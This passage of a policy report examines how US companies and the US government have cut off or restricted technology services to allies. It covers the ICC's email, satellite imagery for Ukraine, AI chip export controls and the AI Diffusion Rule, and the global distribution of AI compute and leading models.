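A clause like this binds the companies but not the US government. If Washington imposed sanctions on an Israeli ministry, Google and Amazon would have to break either the contract or US law, and Google's denial suggests it would obey the law.

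### Satellite images for Ukraine

Ukraine's forces received many of their commercial satellite images through the Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery system (GEGD), a US government website. The government buys the images from companies such as Maxar and gives account holders access.

In early March 2025 President Donald Trump paused military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the intelligence pause on 5 March, Arab News reported. A Ukrainian military source told Seyler (2025), of ABC News, that satellite images stopped the next day. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the satellite imagery portal, said it had suspended access under the administration's directive on Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025).

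Blocking accounts was enough to cut Ukrainian users off from Maxar's satellite images. The users received notices that cited "an administrative request", according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025). Maxar said the US government had made the decision and that nothing had changed for the company's other customer programmes. On 12 March, users confirmed that access was returning, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). The images had been unavailable for about six days.

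Satellite companies told Breaking Defense that the US government had not stopped them from photographing Ukraine. Ukraine or a friendly government could therefore, in principle, have bought images from them directly. The intelligence that American agencies produce themselves is much harder to replace. According to an overview from Carleton University in Canada, Ukrainian forces depend heavily on real-time targeting data, and other NATO members have their own intelligence capabilities but have traditionally followed the American lead.

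The overview also says that the pause significantly reduced Ukraine's ability to make precision strikes and follow Russian movements. This is plausible, but the effect of the lost data is hard to isolate because the pause was short and coincided with a halt in arms deliveries. According to Euromaidan Press, the purpose was to pressure President Volodymyr Zelensky to negotiate with Russia. Other countries noticed the pause, and some American partners were reportedly reconsidering what intelligence they share with Washington, much as Farrell and Newman would expect of states that fear a cutoff.

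### The International Criminal Court's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. It has no armed forces, but it used the same American office software as many governments. At the start of 2025, more than 90 percent of its work depended directly or indirectly on US companies, according to a court official cited in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026).

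On 6 February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, according to JusticeInfo. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the person named. In May, the Associated Press report *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) stated, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

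Smith denied in June that Microsoft had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft said in a written statement that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". This does not contradict Quell, who had written about Khan's address, because Khan could lose his account while the court kept its own.

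Both sides' accounts start with the American sanctions, but they disagree over who disconnected Khan. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the court had made the decision (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Martin Wrigley, an MP, objected that Khan had no reason to give up his own account. Milward answered that the court can switch its users on and off, just as Parliament's digital service can. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct this evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a digest of a story in The Register. The company went back to saying that it had been in contact with the court throughout, which leaves open who made the decision.

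The MPs asked whether the same thing could happen to Britain. Milward thought it very unlikely, because technology is one of America's largest exports and a company that willingly cut off customers would not last long. He added that Microsoft's British data centres are "not on wheels", that the company would defend government customers in American courts, and that a service called Azure Local can run some workloads without a connection for a time. But he also said that only 1,800 of the roughly 10,000 AI services on Azure were available from models located in Britain.

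Data centres in Britain would offer little protection against sanctions, which bind the company wherever its machines are. A lawsuit might succeed, but the customer could be without the service while the case is pending. Azure Local comes closest to addressing the MPs' concern, though only for certain kinds of work and for a limited period.

In October 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source alternative developed for the German public sector, according to University of Reading's *'ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech'* (2025). European suppliers could also withdraw. In September 2026, with wider American sanctions expected, the Dutch cloud and secure email provider ProcoliX stopped working for the court, according to the Russian outlet CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным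 уголовным судом* (2026). A few days later Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) relayed a claim by Geert-Jan Knops, a defence lawyer at the court, that Microsoft had left as well. The claim is unconfirmed and came through TASS, the Russian state news agency, while the court is seeking the arrest of Russia's president.

The United States imposed sanctions on the whole court on 9 October 2026. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’* that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and the dollar, and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. The same day, the US Treasury issued a licence for certain transactions in telecommunications and enterprise software, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). The court can therefore keep some American software for now, but Washington can revoke the licence.

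The European Union could respond with a "blocking statute" that would forbid European companies to comply with the American sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". Knops doubts that European protection would remove the risk for banks, and the Asser Institute's sanctions specialist expects the sanctions to frighten off companies in Europe as well as in the United States. A government that buys European technology to escape American pressure has to check whether its new supplier also needs American customers, banks or parts.

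### Company decisions and state orders

| Case | Who decided | Means | Duration | What the user turned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Google, after staff protests | Let the contract expire | Permanent for that contract, with nine months' notice | Other suppliers |
| Starlink near Kherson | Musk, reportedly | Deactivated terminals in one area | Uncertain | No known substitute |
| Satellite images for Ukraine | US government | Blocked accounts on its own portal | About six days | Direct purchase remained possible |
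| ICC prosecutor's email | US government imposed sanctions; Microsoft and court staff differ on who closed the account | Disconnected one user | No end date | Proton Mail; later OpenDesk for the court |
| Unit 8200's cloud services | Microsoft | Disabled some subscriptions | No end date | Amazon's cloud, reportedly |

When a company refuses a customer, its competitors can step in. The Pentagon could hire other firms for Project Maven, and Unit 8200 could plan a move to Amazon. American sanctions bind every American supplier, so the ICC had to look for a replacement abroad. A company also reportedly made the decision to cut off Starlink, but the troops near Beryslav could not switch to a competitor in the middle of an attack. The number of available substitutes may matter as much to the user as whether a company or a government withdraws the service.

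The right precaution also varies. A contract like Nimbus might have protected Unit 8200 from Microsoft's decision, but it would not have protected Khan from sanctions. An air-gapped copy of an AI model would keep working after either kind of withdrawal. But no stored copy could have replaced what Ukraine lost in March 2025, because satellite images of a battlefield go out of date within days or hours. A ministry that runs its own model but feeds it another country's intelligence has the same weakness.

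None of the five cases involved a supplier withdrawing a frontier model, and only Google's and Microsoft's decisions about military customers clearly concerned AI services. Five publicised cases also cannot show how often suppliers or governments withdraw services. Each became known because somebody disclosed it: Google's employees, people who knew of Musk's order, Ukrainian users who shared their notices, court staff, and The Guardian's sources. Microsoft says that customer confidentiality prevents it from discussing its work for the ICC in any detail, and most suppliers have similar rules. There may be many more withdrawals that neither the supplier nor the customer disclosed.

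Threats are even harder to count. A government may be able to influence an ally just by hinting at a cutoff. If the ally gives way, it keeps its service, and journalists have no outage to investigate. A supplier may also drop a customer before anyone orders it to, as ProcoliX reportedly did.

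## 2021 to January 2025: Chip controls and the sorting of allies into tiers

The cutoffs described so far each affected a single user or group of users. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict access to AI chips, first for China and later for most of the world, including many of its allies.

Until then Washington had relied mainly on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. In April 2021 the department added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the chip designer Phytium. But a new subsidiary would not be on the list, and a factory in Taiwan could often make chips for a listed institute without sending anything through the United States.

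### How a US rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Commerce Department began by sending "is-informed" letters in 2022 to certain American makers of chips and chip-making tools. Each letter told the company that it now needed a licence for named items or customers. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* explains that the rule of 7 October 2022 turned the requirements in those letters into general law. Such letters require very little procedure, and one provision of the new rule even let officials give the notice orally if they followed it with a written version within two working days.

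Suppose that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has a chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in Shanghai. The chip never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) nevertheless brings it under American law if it passes three tests:

1. The chip, or the computer that contains it, is powerful enough to be on the Commerce Department's control list.
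2. The chip is the "direct product" of certain American software or technology, or it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
3. The seller knows that the chip is going to China, or into a computer that is going there.

This is a foreign direct product rule, so it can cover a chip with no American parts. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines and design software, so the second test excludes very few advanced chips. If a chip meets all three tests, the seller needs a US licence, and officials start from a presumption of refusal.

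One related rule extended the controls to parts for any Chinese supercomputer that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and exceeds 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at high precision. Another extended them to foreign-made goods for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. A separate provision required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even with equipment that American law did not otherwise cover.

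The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls on military grounds, saying China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, plan logistics, run autonomous systems and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Its most specific example was the university's two Tianhe supercomputers, which ran on American processors and which officials believed were used in nuclear weapons work. Much of the rest is general assertion, as is common when the evidence is secret. The Bureau also argued that China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so a seller cannot tell where a chip will end up. If this is true, banning sales only to military customers would fail, but the argument also justifies denying chips to very many civilians.

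The chip licence requirements did not apply to deemed exports, so American companies could still let their Chinese engineers work with the controlled technology inside the United States.

### Calculating a chip's performance

The 2022 rule caught a data-centre chip only if it was fast in two respects: its calculations and its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that calculated at the same speed but exchanged data more slowly. It could sell these to China legally. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) conceded that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the test of connection speed and adopted a simpler measure, total processing performance (TPP):

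TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can in theory perform each second. The formula doubles this figure because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number the chip works with. Data sheets normally give the doubled figure, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

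An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives practically the same score. Some data sheets list double the 16-bit speed, a figure that assumes the chip can skip many zeros in the data, but TPP does not count this shortcut.

The 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could wire more of them together. But each small chip would have the same density as the H100, about 19.4, so it would still be controlled, because the rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

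A second band covers weaker chips, those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. To sell these to a non-military customer in China, an exporter could notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a full licence.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Area | Density | Status for China under the 2023 rule |
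|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | Licence, presumed refusal |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Licence, presumed refusal |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Outside both bands |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule and kept the chip just under the rule's limits. Its total processing performance is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. The rule also covers chips that score at least 1,600 if their performance density is 3.2 or higher, but the H20's density is 2.9.

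By this measure the H20 has 15 percent of an H100's performance, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory, which TPP doesn't measure. The H20 reads its memory somewhat faster than the standard H100. A military that already has a model's weights cares more about running it than about training another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later set a limit on memory speed in addition to the one on TPP.

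### From China to third countries

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Officials would normally approve applications from the newly covered countries, unless the buyer's parent company was Chinese. Even so, governments on good terms with Washington now needed its consent to equip a large data centre.

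The rule did little to restrict remote access. A Chinese company could still rent time on controlled chips in someone else's data centre, and the Bureau only asked cloud providers and others for comments on how it might regulate such access.

The Bureau had already received 43 responses to the 2022 rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse legitimate business to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods. Several commenters wanted more consultation or more time. The Bureau simplified some of the text, but answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts.

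Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "small yard and a high fence", according to *Echoes of Export Control Past* by Forecast International, a defence analysis firm. He meant strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. Within a year, the controls had expanded to cover more technologies.

### Why Washington needed the Dutch and the Japanese

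Blocking finished chips achieves little in the long run if China can make its own. Chip factories need hundreds of kinds of machine, and American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research lead in many of them. But they do not make the lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, while ASML and Japan's Nikon both make the generation before it. Japan's Tokyo Electron dominates the machines that coat silicon with light-sensitive chemicals.

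If the United States had acted alone, Chinese factories could have bought competing Dutch and Japanese machines instead of American ones. American toolmakers would have lost sales, and the controls would have delayed China only slightly. Washington could have tried to restrict the foreign machines with another direct product rule, since many contain American technology. But that would have given ASML and its Japanese rivals a reason to remove the American parts, which is the reaction Farrell and Newman warn of. The usual forum for such controls, the 42-country Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could have blocked them there.

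The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan required export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment from 23 July. The Netherlands, under American pressure, had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. From 1 September 2023 it also required export licences for the better models of the older generation. Neither country named China in its rule.

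The Netherlands and Japan gave up future sales in one of their companies' largest markets and risked Chinese retaliation. ASML lost little at first, because China's share of its machine sales roughly doubled in 2023 as Chinese factories stocked up and bought models that the rules still allowed. In return for these concessions, the two governments kept the power to decide on licenses, and Washington exempted countries with equivalent controls from parts of its own equipment rules. The value of that power became clear in October 2023, when the United States claimed authority over some sales to China of two older ASML models that the Dutch rule had left out. The Netherlands regained the decision in September 2024 by requiring its own licenses for both models, a restriction close to the one Washington wanted.

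South Korea's position was different because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory-chip factories in China that depend on American tools. In October 2023 the United States gave the two companies open-ended permission to supply those factories, so the plants kept running, but only with American consent.

### The 2024 national security memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (Executive Office of the President, 2024), which is useful mainly for showing what the government thought it was defending. The memorandum acknowledges that the recent shift in AI happened mostly outside government and that private companies hold most of the computing power and expertise behind it. It compares AI to radar, GPS and nuclear propulsion, which American security institutions had pioneered. For AI, those institutions would have to obtain the technology from companies.

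The memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned computing facilities and, where appropriate, to build sites that could run frontier models. It directed intelligence officials to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and how foreign actors might disrupt them. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for testing new models before and after release, with other agencies running classified tests. All of this testing was voluntary for developers.

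One passage made it a national security priority to bring skilled AI workers from abroad, which is hard to reconcile with any rule that treats showing them technology as an export. Another warned that foreign actors might obtain American intellectual property through "gray-zone methods, such as technology transfer and data localization requirements". An ally that wants to keep its military data and a copy of the model at home may be asking for both. The United States promised to work with allies on AI governance, but it also had reasons to be wary of demands that would make them less dependent on it.

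### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions that varied by country. The rule also added the weights of leading closed models to the export control list.

| Group | Chips | Closed weights of the most advanced models |
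|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners | No licence for companies based there, once they certify how they will use the chips | No licence for companies based there |
| Most other countries | National cap, with separate allowances for small orders and approved data-centre operators | Presumed refusal for local organisations |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal |

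The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores 15,824, so the cap equaled about 49,900 of them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* rounds this to 50,000, and a country could double it by giving Washington certain assurances. Because the cap was based on performance, it would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so the cap equaled only about 22,000 of those.

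ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that every country in the middle group had the same cap. Under that cap, India, with 1.4 billion people, could import no more chips than Malta.

A single organisation could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the national cap. A defence ministry could run a large model for its staff on far fewer chips, but training a leading model would take 1,700 H100s almost five years. It would take 50,000 H100s about two months. Both estimates assume that training requires 10^26 operations and that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

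#### Cloud companies and local operators

A company could avoid the national caps by becoming an approved data-centre operator. Companies from the top group could get a single approval to build almost anywhere. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in top-group countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep half in the United States.

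An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could install 7 percent of them, or 70,000, in Poland, which was in the middle group. That is more than all Polish buyers together could import under the ordinary cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips for approved operators did not count towards the host country's cap.

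A Polish operator could also seek approval, and by 2027 it could have owned up to 320,000 H100s in one country, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. But this required an arrangement between the two governments, and the operator had to meet American security standards and report to Washington twice a year with a list of its current customers. If either government ended the arrangement, the operator could lose its status. It also could not have ties to "military end users", including joint research. The text does not limit this phrase to the armed forces of adversaries. Officials would presumably have applied that limit, but on a literal reading a Polish operator that worked with the Polish army might not have qualified.

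#### Closed weights

The licence requirement for weights applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, even above that threshold. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a stronger open-weight model.

The rule would have treated the allied ministry considered earlier differently depending on its country. In Berlin, it could have received an air-gapped copy of a leading American model without a licence if it met the security conditions, while in Warsaw it would have needed a licence that officials would refuse by default. The Polish ministry could still have used the model over a network, because the rule did not prohibit remote access, and an American company could have hosted the model in a secure Polish data centre. The ministry could also have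 downloaded an open model. The rule thus left the middle group with access to the best models but withheld copies they could run themselves, which would have given them the most control.

It also covered models trained outside the United States, because a new direct product rule applied to weights produced in any foreign data centre equipped with controlled chips. If a Polish company had trained a closed model past the threshold on Nvidia chips in Warsaw, it would have needed American permission to export the weights or even to give them to another company in Poland.

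#### The split inside the EU and NATO

Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The group included 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States. Poland, the Baltic states, Romania, Czechia, Greece, Portugal and Turkey were among those left out. Several of these border Russia or Ukraine, and Poland spends a larger share of its income on defence than any other ally.

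The split also cut across the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. A German company that received chips under the exemption had to promise not to pass them to an organisation in Poland without American authorisation. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day of the announcement. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The Polish government also protested.

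#### The case for the rule and against it

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI to the rest of the world. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would guard against the security risks of AI without stifling innovation. Officials worried about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and chips reaching China through third countries. According to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025), they also presented the rule as easing sales to friendly buyers, since many orders would no longer need individual licences.

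That was true for buyers in the top group and for small orders elsewhere. It was much less true for a large buyer in Warsaw or Lisbon, where the 2023 rule had not required a licence and the new one did. Concern about smuggling gives some reason to watch third countries, but it does little to justify a uniform cap. The risk that chips will pass through a country to China depends on its customs service and its companies, yet the rule gave Portugal the same allowance as countries with far weaker controls.

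Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" that would stifle innovation, as Defense One reported. The company had an interest in selling more chips, but independent critics made a similar complaint about the whole policy. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls*, a study in a Berkeley law journal, that even well-run controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits, and that excessive ones reduce American revenue and harm relations with allies. In January 2025, though, restricted customers could not easily replace the most powerful American chips, since no other country could supply comparable ones in large numbers.

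The next administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with it. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the administration's description of the rule as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". But allied governments had already seen the list, and more than half of NATO's members knew that the United States had been prepared to group them with countries that were not its allies.

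### AUKUS: fewer licences for two allies

Australia and Britain were in the top group. Unlike the other partners, they also belonged to AUKUS, which they had formed with the United States in September 2021. AUKUS is best known for its plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part, or "pillar", covers other military technology, including AI and autonomous systems.

American munitions rules were an obstacle because engineers in the three countries could need a licence for each exchange of a drawing or a piece of software. In December 2023 Congress provided for an exemption if both partners had export controls comparable to America's. To meet the condition, Australia made it an offence in 2024 to supply certain military technology to most foreigners inside Australia without a permit. Australian researchers now faced something like the American deemed-export rule when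 they worked with most foreign colleagues. The State Department certified both countries in August 2024, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. Australia's government expected it to cover more than 70 percent of the American munitions exports that had needed licences.

The exemption applies only if the sender and recipient are both approved and the goods stay within the three countries. Excluded technologies, including much missile technology and naval nuclear propulsion, still need licences. The exemption also does not oblige anyone to share technology. Washington's refusal to give Britain the F-35's source code was a decision about the programme, and removing the need for a licence would not have changed it.

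The best-documented AI exchange came before the exemption. In April 2023 the three countries flew a joint swarm of drones over Upavon in southern England, working with ground vehicles to detect and track military targets. According to the British Ministry of Defence, they swapped AI models and retrained them during flight. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced that they would use common algorithms on P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from each other's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines. Sharing such tools is valuable because a partner can then change a model as well as use it. But these are specialised tools for recognising objects and sounds, which governments commissioned and could exchange through official channels. The exemption probably matters more to companies that want to build future tools together.

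It does not cover the frontier models that the three armed forces also want, because commercial AI generally falls under the Commerce Department's dual-use rules, as Cremean explains. When Washington restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the order covered "any foreign national", according to Forecast International, and that included Australians and Britons.

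## 2025–2026: Who holds the computing power and the leading models

The chip rules were based on the assumption that Washington could decide who gets computing power. Its ability to do so depends partly on who already has computing power. No government publishes a register of AI chips, so researchers have to rely on company announcements, customs records and lists of data centres, all of which are incomplete.

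### Large clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on large clusters of AI chips. To qualify, a cluster needed chips suited to training large models and, when it opened, at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading cluster. The researchers used automated Google searches and existing lists such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and looked up each system's chips, owner and location by hand. They found 501 clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and another 225 from earlier years.

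In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing performance in this dataset and China about 15 percent. American clusters had the computing power of about 850,000 Nvidia H100s, Chinese clusters 110,000 and EU clusters 50,000. The American lead over China is five to one by the percentages and almost eight to one by the H100 totals. The percentages compare chips at 16-bit arithmetic, while the H100 totals use the lowest precision each chip supports. A chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic counts for half as much in the H100 totals, and Chinese clusters apparently contain more such chips.

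The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's computing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. The team trusts the national shares because they agree with other evidence, but a single newly discovered cluster could shift them. The Chinese figures are the least certain. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat similar data as a minimum for China because so little about its clusters is public.

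Ownership of computing power has changed more than its location. Companies owned less than 40 percent of the measured performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. In 2019 the leading machine belonged to the US Department of Energy. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips and hardware that cost about $7 billion. The shift may be larger than these figures show, since companies publish less about their machines than governments do.

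### The newest figures

Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade records give a fair idea of where the chips go next. According to an October 2026 count based on these records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI is a research group that also worked on the cluster study.

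The American share of new computing power reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is about 18 percent by number of chips but 10 percent by computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls.

Customs records rely on declarations, which can be inaccurate. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

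Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates are based on chip sellers' financial reports, analysts' research and press coverage, and they assign each chip to its owner wherever the chip is located. A Microsoft chip in London therefore counts toward the American companies' 71 percent but not toward the 72 percent that went to the United States.

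The companies that build the models often rent the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These estimates have wide margins of error, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A ministry with remote access to Claude may therefore depend on the company that rents chips to Anthropic as well as on Anthropic itself.

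A holder's share of the world's computing power also shrinks quickly unless it keeps buying chips. The computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continues, a ministry that buys chips only once will see its share fall by about three-quarters in 18 months. Counts in H100-equivalents may understate how fast capacity is growing, because they measure only a chip's peak speed. When Epoch took memory and the links between chips into account, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone.

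### When is a country's compute sovereign?

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides control of AI compute into three questions: how much compute is on a country's territory, which countries the data centres' owners are from, and which countries the chip suppliers are from. It covers nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the world market.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a study that counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large interconnected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips, spread across 33 countries, and only 24 of those countries had hardware for training models. European cloud providers played a small role worldwide but a larger one in their own region. The study covers public clouds, so it leaves out clusters that companies or governments keep for themselves. Its count of regions also shows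 which countries have some capacity, but not how much.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

| Question | China's position | Is its compute sovereign? |
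|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | About 2 million H100-equivalents in China | Yes |
| Who owns them? | Mostly Chinese companies | Yes |
| Who designed them? | Huawei and American companies, with smuggled chips making up about a third of the total | Partly |
| Can China replace them with its own? | Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 | Not at the scale it wants |

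Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, judging by the chips' specifications. But those figures leave out smuggled chips, and including them could make Nvidia the largest source again. The estimate of smuggled computing power ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if the company cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

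Chinese companies can also use more compute than China holds, because American rules still generally let them rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates do not include this rented capacity. Although it is legal, it is the part of its compute supply that China controls least, because Washington could change the rules.

The United States does well on all three of the original questions, yet it relies on Taiwan to make and package its chips. In smaller countries, the gap between what their companies do and what happens on their soil can be wider. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from materials to finished services. Companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine of these elements, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnam is the reverse. Its companies occupy one element, while activity on its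 territory accounts for four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov point out that neither hosting a company's headquarters nor hosting the activity itself is enough to give a government control.

Several governments, including those of France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have started investing in domestic computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that most of these projects were small compared with the leading American clusters, and noted that the US government could deny them chips. Chip deals made since that study may change each country's share of computing power.

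### Who makes the leading models

The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg that uses Epoch's data up to August 2026. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. At first Kimi was available only by remote access, but Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

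In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. An ally that rules out Chinese models on security grounds therefore accepts almost twice the lag.

There is little sign that the general gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026, which means they have improved about as fast as closed ones.

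The gap is wider in cyber operations, meaning finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks. On 16 October Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later, so the figure may already be out of date.

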